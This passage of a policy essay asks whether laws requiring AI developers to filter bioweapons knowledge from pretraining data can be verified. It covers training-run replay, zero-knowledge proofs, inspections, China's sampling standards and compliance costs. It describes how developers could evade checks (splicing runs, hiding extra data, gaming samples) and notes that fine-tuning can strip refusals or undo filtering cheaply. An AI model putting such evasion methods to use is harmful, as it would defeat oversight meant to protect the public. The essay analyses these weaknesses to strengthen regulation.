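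The test is much less informative when the knowledge doesn't come back. A developer that used Anthropic's removable modules might get the same result after training on every virology paper it could find and then deleting the virology module. That would hardly matter to a regulator who cares only about risk, but the developer would have breached a duty to filter. Testing a model is therefore less useful for enforcing a law that regulates the data than one that regulates the model itself.

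### A small public model trained on the same data

In *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025), Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues at the AI company Martian propose that every laboratory releasing a frontier model also publish a miniature version within one to three months. Outsiders could then examine the miniature in detail. It would have between 0.5 and 5 percent of the original's parameters. The laboratory would train it on the same data as the original and then train it to imitate the original, a step called distillation. The researchers estimate that an 8-billion-parameter version would cost about $93,000.

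The proposal is meant to help safety research and isn't presented as a check on filtering, but it could become one. Outsiders could test the small model on virology, fine-tune it, and compare it with other models of its size. The size limits aren't necessarily a problem, because filtering had an obvious effect on the Deep Ignorance models, which were also small.

The check works only if both models trained on the same data, which outsiders cannot confirm. A company could cheat by training the small model on a well-filtered corpus and the large one on everything. Upadhyay and colleagues propose that laboratories submit compliance reports, which national AI safety institutes could audit. But an auditor would need access to the training data to confirm that it was the same for both models, and with that access she could inspect the filter directly.

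The cost estimate makes this worse. It allows 5,700 hours of chip time for training the small model from scratch. By the usual rule of thumb of about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, that is enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on perhaps 200 billion tokens, while a leading corpus contains trillions. The small model would therefore have to learn from a sample, which the company would choose. Training it on the whole corpus would cost far more.

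If a company's filter was bad, the law would also require it to publish a small model containing the hazardous knowledge. Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security evaluation before release, which reduces that risk, but a regulator could then read the evaluation instead of testing the published model.

### Replaying the training run

Proving that a document was in a training corpus is easier than proving that it wasn't. If the model recites a single page of the document, that can prove it was there. To prove that hazardous documents were absent, an inspector has to establish that the declared dataset contains none and that the developer used no other data. She can check the first by searching the dataset, if she has it. But if the company also trained on a folder of virology papers and left it out of the dataset it gave her, she won't find the folder by searching that dataset.

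Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, took on this problem. They wanted a procedure by which a developer could convince an inspector that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. It works roughly like this:

1. Before training, the developer computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset. The fingerprint determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it reads the documents, so changing a single document would change both.
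2. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights so far.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives the inspector the data, the code and the checkpoints.
4. The inspector tests whether each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the documents the model had just read. Models briefly overfit to recent documents, so a fake checkpoint tends to stand out.
5. For a few segments, especially suspicious ones, the inspector repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and compares the results.

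If the inspector samples 1 percent of the documents, the new tests take about 1.3 percent as much computing power as the original training run, plus whatever she uses to repeat segments of that run. Repeating the whole run would be far more thorough, but a government that did so routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers it audited combined.

Choi and colleagues then tried to cheat their own procedure, mostly with a small model of 124 million parameters. They joined the beginning of one training run to the end of another, which would hide what the second model had learned early on. But the weights jumped at the join, and the checkpoints after the join showed no memory of the documents from before it. When they smoothed the jump by inventing intermediate checkpoints, those checkpoints failed the memory test.

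The folder of virology papers is harder to catch. The memory test can't find it because the inspector can't test for documents she doesn't know about. Repeating a segment of training can reveal extra data, because that data changes the resulting weights. This method detected an extra 50 percent of similar web text in one segment, and an extra 5 percent of computer code. But Choi and colleagues concede that they would miss modest additions to a few segments. A developer can also leave out some declared documents to make room for the secret ones, which removes one warning sign.

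Five percent of a segment would be a large amount of virology text. In the invented corpus from the discussion of error rates, one document in a thousand was hazardous. If the developer secretly put all of those back and spread them evenly, they would make up about 0.1 percent of each segment, compared with about 5 percent for the computer code in that experiment. Even without cheating, two training runs never produce exactly the same weights, because of small variations in the hardware, and the effect of so small an addition might be impossible to distinguish from those differences.

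The procedure also has practical limits. The inspector needs hardware that can reproduce the original training. She also needs to see the company's most valuable secrets, so Choi and colleagues suggest doing the work on a secure computer cluster cut off from the internet. The procedure doesn't cover reinforcement learning, a common later stage of training, because the developer can't fix that data in advance. Choi and colleagues call the procedure an opening proposal and don't claim that it is provably secure.

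Some developers could let outsiders check without any of these precautions. Choi and colleagues could run their tests on EleutherAI's Pythia models because EleutherAI had published the exact order of the training data. A properly filtered corpus shouldn't be dangerous to publish, but a company worried about copyright or its competitors will presumably refuse.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and their costs

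A zero-knowledge proof is a short cryptographic certificate that a specified computation took place, and anyone can check it in seconds without seeing the private inputs. In principle, a developer could use one to prove to a regulator that it trained a model on a particular dataset without revealing the dataset or the model.

Such a proof takes little computation to check but a great deal to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews systems that prove single steps of fine-tuning for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each step takes two to four minutes to prove, about a thousand times longer than the step itself. At that rate, a three-month training run would take around 250 years to prove on the same amount of hardware. That is probably an underestimate, because the fine-tuning changes only a small add-on to the model, while pretraining changes every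 weight.

The expense may fall. For the easier task of proving that a model produced a given answer, the review lists an older system that needed about 0.4 seconds per token on a 13-billion-parameter model, and a newer commercial one that needs about 0.02 seconds per token on a model more than twice the size. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that an objection based only on cost could become outdated.

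The proofs' limited scope is a more lasting difficulty, because proving that some training steps used the declared data doesn't rule out other steps that used something else. The fine-tuning proofs take the large base model as given, so they don't cover its pretraining. To show that it used no undeclared data, the developer would have to prove every step from the random starting weights to the exact weights it released. Even then, the regulator would have a proof about a dataset she had never seen, and would need another proof that the dataset had been adequately filtered.

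*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by proving how well a model predicts text, without involving the training data. The developer first commits to a set of weights, so that it can't change them later. The auditor then chooses the text, and the developer proves how well those weights predict it. Proving the parts of the computation that the system covers took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

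This would be a good way to run a capability test on a secret model, because the company couldn't swap in a safer one after seeing the questions. But it would still have the weaknesses of capability tests, and a company could pass without cheating even if its model contained the knowledge being tested for but didn't reveal it in its answers.

Some specialised chips can certify which program they ran, so an inspector could use them to check compliance faster. Xia and colleagues point out that the inspector would then have to trust the chips' manufacturer. She would also have to know that the company hadn't trained the model on any other chips.

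### How copyright law manages without verification

Regulators already struggle to check from outside whether companies filter copyrighted text. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering*, found that the EU's voluntary Code asks companies to describe their filtering methods but relies entirely on trust. According to the paper, the AI Office waits until someone reports or detects an infringement before checking whether a company really filtered its data. The paper concludes that regulators lack the tools to confirm that filtering prevented an infringement. It was written in January 2026, before the Office had its enforcement powers. The Office has since begun sending formal requests for information, but the companies still supply the answers.

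Nobody verifies the filters that companies use to comply with copyright law. Critics can fairly cite this as a warning, because the same officials would probably enforce a biosecurity filter in much the same way. Advocates might reply that copyright law still works to some extent.

Copyright law works because authors and publishers do much of the policing. A newspaper knows its own articles, has a financial reason to look for them in a model's answers, and can sue. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft and produced examples of answers that closely resembled its articles. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal records that no model card would include. Even so, Kyrychenko and colleagues stress that most rights holders find it difficult to discover whether a model trained on their work.

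Hazardous biology has no equivalent of the newspaper that checks whether a company trained on its articles. A virologist whose paper stays in the corpus loses nothing and may be glad to have it included. The filter protects the potential victims of an attack, but they don't know which documents to look for and may have no right to sue until an attack has happened. Self-reporting would therefore be weaker in biosecurity than in copyright, and a regulator would have to do the checking that rights holders do now.

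### Inspectors with inside access

Advocates of a mandate can accept nearly all of this and reply that inspectors should have access inside the company. Tax authorities and bank supervisors demand a company's records instead of trying to deduce its accounts from its public behaviour, and the law punishes people who falsify those records.

An inspector with the right to enter could read the instructions for labelling hazardous documents, run the company's classifier on her own examples, and search the filtered corpus. She could compare the training system's logs of loaded files with the list of files that passed the filter, and interview the engineers separately. She could also check whether the declared data accounts for all the computing power the company used, which would expose a large secret dataset but not a small one.

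Whistleblowers may be more useful than mathematical checks for catching a company that secretly trains on a small number of prohibited papers. Somebody has to collect the papers, add them to the training run and alter the logs, and in a big company several people would probably notice. Legal protection would make it safer for them to report it. Penalties for false statements would also help, because an engineer who might sign a vague assurance would think harder before signing a specific lie.

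An inspection also doesn't have to catch every cheat. Choi and colleagues assume that a developer will lie only if it is confident of getting away with it, which seems a reasonable description of a large company. Companies have fairly little reason to cheat, since running a filter can be cheap compared with training, and it's hard to see what they would gain commercially from weapons protocols. They might well want to keep some ordinary virology that the rule requires them to remove. But carelessness is probably a bigger danger than fraud, and careless companies don't usually forge the logs that an inspector would check.

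In the most thorough recent example of inside access, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, rather than how the company filtered its data. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from METR's findings that lists internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power among the things it saw.

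Access to the private version of Anthropic's risk report clearly made a difference to outside review. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a factor above two considered plausible. METR could compare the two versions, which nobody could do from the published report alone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

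The public saw much less of the evidence than METR did. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing. These disclosures help, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second opinion is especially useful in such cases.

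Redactions aren't always so heavy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models. Apart from a few exceptions noted in the report, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Companies seem to redact more when the subject is more commercially sensitive.

A filtering inspection would probably resemble the November case more closely. The composition of a training corpus is a trade secret, and details of what the filter missed would help anyone planning an attack, so the inspectors themselves would have good reasons to keep most of their evidence out of the published report.

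METR also needed Anthropic's permission to visit, and it did not audit the training data for hazardous documents. A company with something to hide could have refused. A regulator acting under a statute wouldn't need permission, and it could demand material that a company would rather keep from a non-profit. Governments can already compel disclosure, and Mowshowitz endorses a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

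An inspector with legal powers, the corpus and the logs could establish whether a developer ran a serious filter, and would have a fair chance of catching a large deception. The objection that outsiders can't check compliance is therefore not true of everyone outside the company. It is true of journalists, academics and customers, who can't check a closed model's filter by any method now available and would have to rely on the inspector. It also applies to the inspector when the amount of undeclared data is small. That weakness matters more for a law aimed at a few rare protocols than for one aimed at whole fields of biology, since a secret dataset covering a whole field would be much harder to hide.

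## What a passed compliance check proves

A passed check shows only that a company followed the rules, even if the inspector has seen the logs, the classifier and the corpus. Critics say a company could run the required filter, keep complete records and pass every check, and its model might still be able to explain how to make a virus more transmissible. The false assurance would then lead regulators, customers and the company's own managers to trust the model more than they should.

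China is the best place to test this objection because its training data rules include specific numbers. The rules mostly cover political content, but the same arithmetic applies to content about weapons.

### China's numerical rules

China has two relevant national standards, GB/T 45654-2025 for generative AI services in general and GB/T 45652-2025 for pretraining and fine-tuning data. The standards committee TC260 adopted the data standard in April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*, and both took effect that November.

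The "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, so neither standard is strictly mandatory. But companies have a practical reason to follow them. GB/T 45654-2025 supports the government's filing and registration process for AI services that can shape public opinion, according to its introduction in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

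The final standard contains a 5 percent limit on unwanted training data, 31 categories of risk and a minimum of 10,000 entries for the keyword library, according to the compliance vendor Tech Jacks Solutions. TC260 based it on a technical document from February 2024, which AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) reproduces in English. That document shows how the numbers fit together:

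- **Sources.** A company checks each source of data before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy information", the company can't use the source.
- **Filtering.** The company uses keywords, classifiers and manual spot checks to remove all such information from the remaining data.
- **Manual sample.** People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 percent must be free of all 31 risks.
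- **Automated sample.** Keywords and classifiers check at least 10 percent of the data, and at least 98 percent of that must be free of the risks.

The sampling figures are less binding than they look. The May 2024 draft of GB/T 45654 (in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2024) moved them to an appendix "for reference", and the final version also puts its assessment methods in a reference appendix. But the 2024 draft of the data standard (in CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, 2025) made the same figures a condition of compliance.

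The technical document lists 31 risks, none of which is knowledge of weapons. Eight concern "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, and nine concern discrimination. Another 12 cover commercial violations and violations of people's rights, and the last two cover inaccurate or unreliable content in sensitive services such as medical information. A bomb recipe might count as promoting terrorism or as content that other laws prohibit, but a published paper on influenza transmission almost certainly wouldn't. TC260 mentions biological and chemical weapons only in a general passage, where it tells companies to watch for long-term risks.

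The keyword library has the same gap. It should include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political and legal risks and at least 100 for each type of discrimination, a total of 2,500. The company chooses the other 7,500, which don't have to include any pathogen names.

### What a sample of 4,000 documents can show

Manually checking a sample of 4,000 documents works well for the content TC260 had in mind. The pass mark is 96 percent, so the sample can contain up to 160 unwanted documents. If 5 percent of a corpus is unwanted, the sample will contain about 200 and the company will almost certainly fail. If 3 percent is unwanted, the sample will contain about 120 and the company will almost certainly pass. At a minute per document, one person could read the sample in less than two weeks.

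Hazardous material is much rarer. In the invented corpus from the discussion of error rates, one million of the billion documents, or 0.1 percent, were hazardous. A sample of 4,000 would contain about four of them. Since the pass mark allows 160, a company could skip filtering for weapons and pass every time. A corpus could contain nearly 40 million hazardous documents and still be likely to pass.

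The obvious repair is to allow no hazardous documents in the sample at all. If a share *p* of the corpus is hazardous, the chance that a random sample of *n* documents contains none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a sample of 4,000 from the invented corpus, that gives:

| Filter | Hazardous documents left | Expected number in the sample | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 4 | 2% |
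| 80% recall | 200,000 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 90% recall | 100,000 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 95% recall | 50,000 | 0.2 | 82% |

The stricter rule would catch a company that did nothing, but it is a poor test of how well a company filtered. A filter with 80 percent recall passes nearly half the time, and one with 95 percent recall fails almost one time in five. Two companies with identical filters could easily get different results.

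By the same formula, if 0.075 percent of the corpus were hazardous, an inspector would have a 5 percent chance of finding nothing in 4,000 documents. So an inspector who finds nothing can say with 95 percent confidence that the true share is below about 0.075 percent. In a corpus of a billion documents, that still allows about 750,000 hazardous ones. The unfiltered corpus contained a million, so the clean sample proves little more than that the company did some filtering.

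A bigger sample helps but soon becomes impractical. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1,000 hazardous documents remain in a billion, inspectors would have to read about three million documents and find none that are hazardous. At a minute each, that is 50,000 hours, or nearly 28 years of full-time work for one reader. The reader would also need to be able to recognise a hazardous one.

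A chatbot's tendency to insult people probably depends on how much abusive text it was trained on, so a limit on the share of such text makes sense. But a few complete weapons protocols may be enough to make a model capable of helping someone build a weapon. Nobody knows how many it would take for a large model, so it is hard to say what limit would be safe.

China's limit on each source does a little better here. A website devoted to nerve agents would fail it if nerve agents were on the list, but a scientific archive in which one paper in 25 was hazardous would pass.

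A corpus can pass the automated check and still contain many hazardous documents, even though the check samples a tenth of the data, or 100 million documents out of a billion. TC260's technical document sets the same requirements for the keywords and classifiers that filter the data as for those that check it, so a company could use one set for both. Suppose the corpus starts with a million hazardous documents and the classifier catches 80 percent of them. The company removes everything the classifier flags, then runs it with the same threshold over a tenth of the remaining data. The classifier flags nothing this time, so the corpus scores 100 percent with 200,000 hazardous documents still in it. The corpus would also score 100 percent if the classifier caught only 10 percent of hazardous documents.

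### Records, rituals and good management

Some of the Chinese checks concern only records. Under the draft data standard, an assessor takes at least 100 processed items and checks whether each has a record that the company screened it for risky content, but doesn't check at this step whether the screening was right. The draft also mentions filtering out items "already identified" as risky when the company uses the data. A company whose classifier identified almost nothing would have complete records and almost nothing to remove. The separate sample of 4,000 would expose this if the missed content were common, but probably not if it were rare.

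A company may also assess itself. The technical document then requires signatures from the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for its legal part, though one person can sometimes sign in two roles. The final text of GB/T 45652-2025, published by China's market regulator (SAMR, 2025), is likewise written for both companies assessing themselves and outside assessors.

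The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but left much of what employers had to do unclear, so they set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Some of these reduced discrimination and some didn't, but judges increasingly treated their existence as evidence that an employer was fair. Edelman used the term "symbolic" for structures that show attention to the law, whether or not they achieve its purpose. Her account doesn't require bad faith, only a vague law, companies that work out their own version of compliance, and officials who come to accept it.

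The same could happen with a filtering mandate. "Hazardous" is at least as vague as "discriminatory", and developers know far more about filtering than regulators do. If most developers used a particular classifier at a particular threshold, a regulator might well accept that as the definition of adequate filtering, regardless of what the classifier missed.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can't redo all the work they audit, so they check the organisation's own system for controlling it. The organisation then has a reason to make its work easy to audit. Power called audits "rituals of verification" because they can reassure people without revealing much about the work. For example, an auditor can easily confirm that the keyword library has 10,000 entries without learning whether they are the right words.

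Cary Coglianese and David Lazer are more favourable to rules about process. "Management-based regulation" is their term for laws that require a company to analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it. Food safety law often works this way. A meat processor identifies the points where contamination could occur and monitors them, and the government doesn't have to test every product. Coglianese and Lazer argued in 2003 that this approach suits cases where companies differ a lot and the regulator can't easily measure the result. AI misuse seems to fit, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to judge a filter by counting them. But the regulator has to be able to tell good management from bad, which is easier for food inspectors because they can test meat for salmonella and find out fairly soon whether a plan is working.

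In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn that AI rules written without attention to what compliance can achieve risk becoming "window dressing". They propose asking whether complying with a rule is reasonably likely to reduce the harm at a feasible cost. They also doubt that outside audits solve the problem, because ensuring that auditors are independent and accurate is notoriously difficult.

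These theories explain how a check can become uninformative, but the filter may still be useful. In the invented corpus, a filter with 80 percent recall removes 800,000 hazardous documents whether or not an inspector can prove it. If most companies filter conscientiously because the law tells them to, the law does some good even with a poor check. An uninformative check does harm when somebody relies on a pass to make a decision.

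There isn't much evidence on how well Chinese companies comply. By June 2025 they had registered 401 generative models with the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to SESEC (2025), a European project that monitors Chinese standards. That figure counts filings, which don't establish that the training data is clean, and it predates the final standards taking effect. CSET doubts how enforceable the stricter measures are, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" among Chinese developers. In December 2025, CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) repeated the doubt and noted that the standards body often delays publishing its standards. No public audit of a Chinese company's training data seems to exist, so outsiders can't tell whether the doubt is justified.

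### How a true statement about filtering can mislead

A company can create false assurance without lying or even breaking a rule. In November 2026 the American company Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model with about 500 billion parameters. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says in its introduction that pretraining "filtered harmful content and PII" (personally identifiable information). The same paragraph goes on to biological and chemical weapons, so a reader could easily assume that the harmful content included weapons knowledge.

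About 90 pages later, Reflection describes the filtering in detail. It removed duplicates, personal data and "not safe for work" content, which usually means pornography and similar material. Reflection doesn't mention biology, chemistry or weapons. The list may not be complete, but Reflection says future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms, so this filter probably didn't target weapons.

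The test results support the same conclusion. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has 100 questions about laboratory work with viruses that could be used as weapons. Beam scored 61 percent, the highest of the 13 open-weight models that Reflection compared, though the top five were within one percentage point of each other. A score of 31 percent is above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own fields. Because there is no unfiltered version of Beam for comparison, the score can't prove that Reflection left the virology in, but it is hard to reconcile with an effective filter for dangerous biology.

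Reflection nevertheless rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which under its framework means the model doesn't materially add to the threat compared with similar open-weight models. A model can therefore come first on the pathogen test and keep the rating, as long as similar models score about as well. As further evidence, Reflection gave 20 people without a science background five hours to plan a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, half using Beam and half using a Chinese model, Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the ten Kimi users. Reflection acknowledges that the study was too small to be statistically significant. Beam also refused 63 percent of the most dangerous requests in the BioTIER benchmark, the second-highest rate of the 13 models, but users can remove an open-weight model's refusals by fine-tuning it.

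None of this is dishonest, and Reflection published all the facts needed to see the problem. But if a law had required developers to "filter harmful content from pretraining data", Reflection could have truthfully certified that it complied. A better-drafted law would specify the hazard and require developers to report the filter's effect. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported their model's scores on hazardous questions before and after filtering, and their modest result is more informative than a general statement that a company filtered its data.

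### Filtering as a reason to release a model

False assurance would do the most harm if it led a company to publish the weights of a model it would otherwise have kept on its own servers. Developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a blog post from Britain's AI Security Institute. A weak filter could therefore be worse than none, because once the weights were public, the company couldn't take them back or monitor how people used the model.

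The institute's own experiment illustrates the risk. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that removing viral proteins from the training data worked as intended, and that the effect was stronger in larger models. An inspector would have been right to pass the filter, but reversing its effect by fine-tuning cost only about $80 in computing time, even for the largest models, which had 3 billion parameters.

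The Deep Ignorance experiment suggests that filtering lasts longer in language models. So the same certificate, "filtered in accordance with the standard", could mean strong protection in one kind of model and protection that someone could undo for $80 in another.

It is unclear how often filtering leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have withheld. In an online discussion of O'Brien's research, one participant worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. Another asked which companies were doing so, because they had seen little about filtering from open-source developers. A company that would have released its model anyway does more good by filtering first. The objection applies only to companies that release a model because of the filter and overestimate how well it works.

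### Better checks

Supporters of a mandate can answer that a regulator should test the model as well as the process. China already does some of this through a technical document that requires companies to ask the model at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of them. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of 300 or more questions it should refuse. A company can pass these tests without filtering any data, so a filtering law would need to test the model's knowledge instead.

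Knowledge tests can also give false assurance, since a model that fails 100 questions may be able to answer the next one. But they fail for different reasons than document samples do, so passing both is stronger evidence than passing either alone. Conflicting results are also useful, because an inspector who saw a claim of thorough filtering beside a score of 61 percent on the pathogen test would know to examine the filtering more closely.

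The sampling problem is easier to fix than it appears from the table above, because inspectors don't have to choose documents at random. Suppose an inspector searches the filtered corpus for terms from virology and weapons work. Her search returns 10 million of the billion documents, including 90 percent of the hazardous ones that the filter missed. A random sample of 4,000 search results would include about 72 hazardous documents if the filter had 80 percent recall, and about 18 if it had 95 percent. That difference is clear, whereas a sample of the same size from the whole corpus would include an average of only 0.8 or 0.2.

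She would need her own search terms, since the company's would miss the same papers as its filter. Even then she would miss the remaining 10 percent. But she could also look directly for the papers that worry experts most, which a random sample of 4,000 would almost never include.

An inspector could also test the filter on documents she already knows are hazardous. If she slipped 1,000 of them into the raw data, a filter with 95 percent recall would let through about 50 and one with 80 percent recall about 200. The company would then remove the ones that got through before training. This measures recall directly if her documents resemble the hazardous ones on the web. Synthetic documents may not, since the classifier that did best on them in Anthropic's tests did worse than expected on real ones.

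Targeted checks therefore answer much of the statistical objection. A pass mark designed for common content, like China's, is useless for rare content, but a regulator concerned about weapons would have no reason to copy it. The institutional objection is harder to answer. If the testing procedure is published, companies may over time tune their filters to the inspector's search terms. The inspector would have to keep changing those terms, which takes skilled staff and some independence from the companies.

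Passing the check should also not give a company immunity from lawsuits. The legal protection in the PROACTIV bill makes some sense because a voluntary framework needs to attract companies, but a mandate can be enforced with fines, so it has less need of a reward. A company with immunity would have little legal reason to fix a gap it discovered in its filter after the inspection. Without immunity, it could still be liable for ignoring a danger it knew about.

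In American negligence law, complying with a safety statute usually counts as evidence that a company took care, but doesn't settle the matter. Companies may object that they can't plan if following the rules doesn't protect them. The threat of a lawsuit is weaker than it sounds, because victims of an epidemic would struggle to trace it to one model, and their losses could exceed anything the company could pay. Even if the statute grants no immunity, Edelman's research suggests that judges who see a certificate in every case may gradually come to treat it as proof that the company took care.

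## Compliance costs, small developers and models outside the law

If passing an inspection gives no immunity, a developer has to budget for lawsuits as well as for the filter and the inspection. Critics say a large company would hardly notice the total, while a small one might stop training models. They also say the law wouldn't reach developers abroad, so it could weaken small domestic firms without keeping hazardous models away from anybody. Lawmakers could exempt small firms, which is the usual answer to the objection about cost, but that would leave more models outside the law.

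### What a developer would pay for

No company or regulator seems to have published a breakdown of what a filtering mandate would cost. But the way filters work suggests that some costs would grow with the size of the training run and others would be roughly fixed.

| Cost | What it mainly depends on | Does it grow with the training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Running the classifier | Number of tokens in the corpus | Yes, but more slowly than the cost of training |
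| Building the classifier with experts | How hard the hazard is to recognise | No |
| Lost useful data | What the filter removes and what the company sells | Partly |
| Retraining after an error | Cost of the original run | Yes |
| Documentation | What the regulator asks for | Hardly |
| Audit | The inspector's time | A little |
| Legal risk | The penalty formula | Depends on the statute |

Running the classifier is probably the smallest compliance cost, since it took less than 1 percent of the training computation in the Deep Ignorance experiment. That share is higher for a smaller model trained on the same text, so even this cost, which looks the most proportional, falls more heavily on developers of small models.

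Building a classifier to filter pretraining data costs about the same whatever the size of the model, because a virologist who labels documents for it charges the same for her time. The company has to pay her again whenever the official definition of what must be filtered changes.

How much a company loses by filtering its data depends more on its business than on its size. A company that sells a coding assistant loses very little by removing virology from its training data, but a start-up whose only product is a model for vaccine researchers might no longer have a product it can sell.

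Retraining costs about as much as the original run, whatever the developer's size. But a company that raised money for a single run probably can't survive wasting it, while one that trains several models a year can.

Documentation and audits don't take much less work at a small company than at a large one. METR's visit to Anthropic took METR about 27 person-weeks, not counting the time Anthropic's own staff spent on it. An inspection at a company one fiftieth of the size wouldn't take one fiftieth as long, because the inspector would still have to read the labelling instructions, test the classifier and interview the engineers.

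The penalty formula can also be harder on small firms. If a filtering mandate copied the EU's formula of €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, a company with a turnover of €20 million could in theory owe 75 percent of its turnover, while a very large company could never owe more than 3 percent. Legislators could easily avoid this by dropping the fixed sum for small firms.

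### An invented example

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that compliance has a fixed cost of $5 million, plus other costs equal to 1 percent of the training budget. For a training budget of *B* dollars, the burden as a share of the budget is then 5,000,000 ÷ *B*, plus 1 percent. Now suppose that the government provides a shared classifier, which cuts the fixed cost to $500,000.

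| Training budget | Burden with the company's own classifier | Burden with a shared classifier |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $15 million (1.5%) | $10.5 million (1.05%) |
| $100 million | $6 million (6%) | $1.5 million (1.5%) |
| $20 million | $5.2 million (26%) | $700,000 (3.5%) |

A small firm could easily decide not to train a model at all if the burden were 26 percent, whereas 3.5 percent is an annoyance. The large company barely benefits from the shared classifier because most of its costs are proportional to its training budget.

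The $5 million figure for fixed costs may be too high for the filter itself. EleutherAI and its two partners built a working filter using existing datasets and tests that had cost just over $200,000. If complying did cost millions, most of the money would presumably go toward proving to a regulator that the filter was adequate.

A shared classifier wouldn't remove that expense by itself. The fixed cost would fall to $500,000 only if the regulator also accepted the classifier as sufficient, so that a small firm only had to show that it had run the program properly. Every firm that used the classifier would miss the same documents. Publishing it would also help attackers, so the government might have to run it as a service or give it only to firms it had vetted, and vetting takes time and money.

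Most small AI companies would pay none of these costs directly, because they fine-tune or rent models that others pretrained. The mandate would affect them only if it left fewer or worse models to build on. The developers at risk are the firms, universities and non-profits that pretrain their own models on modest budgets. There aren't many of these, but they include the groups that do much of the public research on filtering.

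### What happened after the EU's data protection law

Critics who expect a mandate to favour large companies can cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied its effect on companies that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and social media buttons. These suppliers process visitors' personal data, so the law gave websites a reason to use fewer of them.

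The researchers selected more than 27,000 websites from the 2,000 most popular in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. They visited the sites throughout 2018, using a connection that made them look like a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used. At the start they found over 375,000 links between websites and suppliers.

Enforcement of the GDPR began on 25 May 2018. A week later, the number of links between websites and their suppliers had fallen by 15 percent, and three quarters of the drop came within two days of that date. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 percent. Google and Facebook drove the increase. In advertising, the number of links fell by 24 percent and concentration rose by 25.3 percent.

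By the end of the year, overall supplier use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels. But advertising, the category regulators had watched most closely, was still 6.3 percent more concentrated than before the law.

Peukert and co-authors, using public data recorded from the perspective of an American user, also found that the GDPR increased concentration and that Google played a dominant role, according to Johnson and colleagues. Jia and co-authors found that the law coincided with lower venture capital investment in EU technology firms. A drop in investment is closer to what small AI developers fear, though many other things could have affected investment at the same time.

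This evidence supports a general suspicion that data rules help big firms, but it doesn't test the invented example, where small developers suffer because they can't spread a fixed cost over a large budget. In the GDPR study, websites dropped small suppliers and kept large ones, perhaps because the large ones had better products or seemed legally safer.

Something similar could happen under a filtering mandate if hospitals and banks bought only from famous AI companies because they trusted their certificates. But they would have less reason to do so than the websites had, because a website could itself be fined for how it shared visitors' data, while a hospital that rents a model wouldn't normally be liable for the developer's filter.

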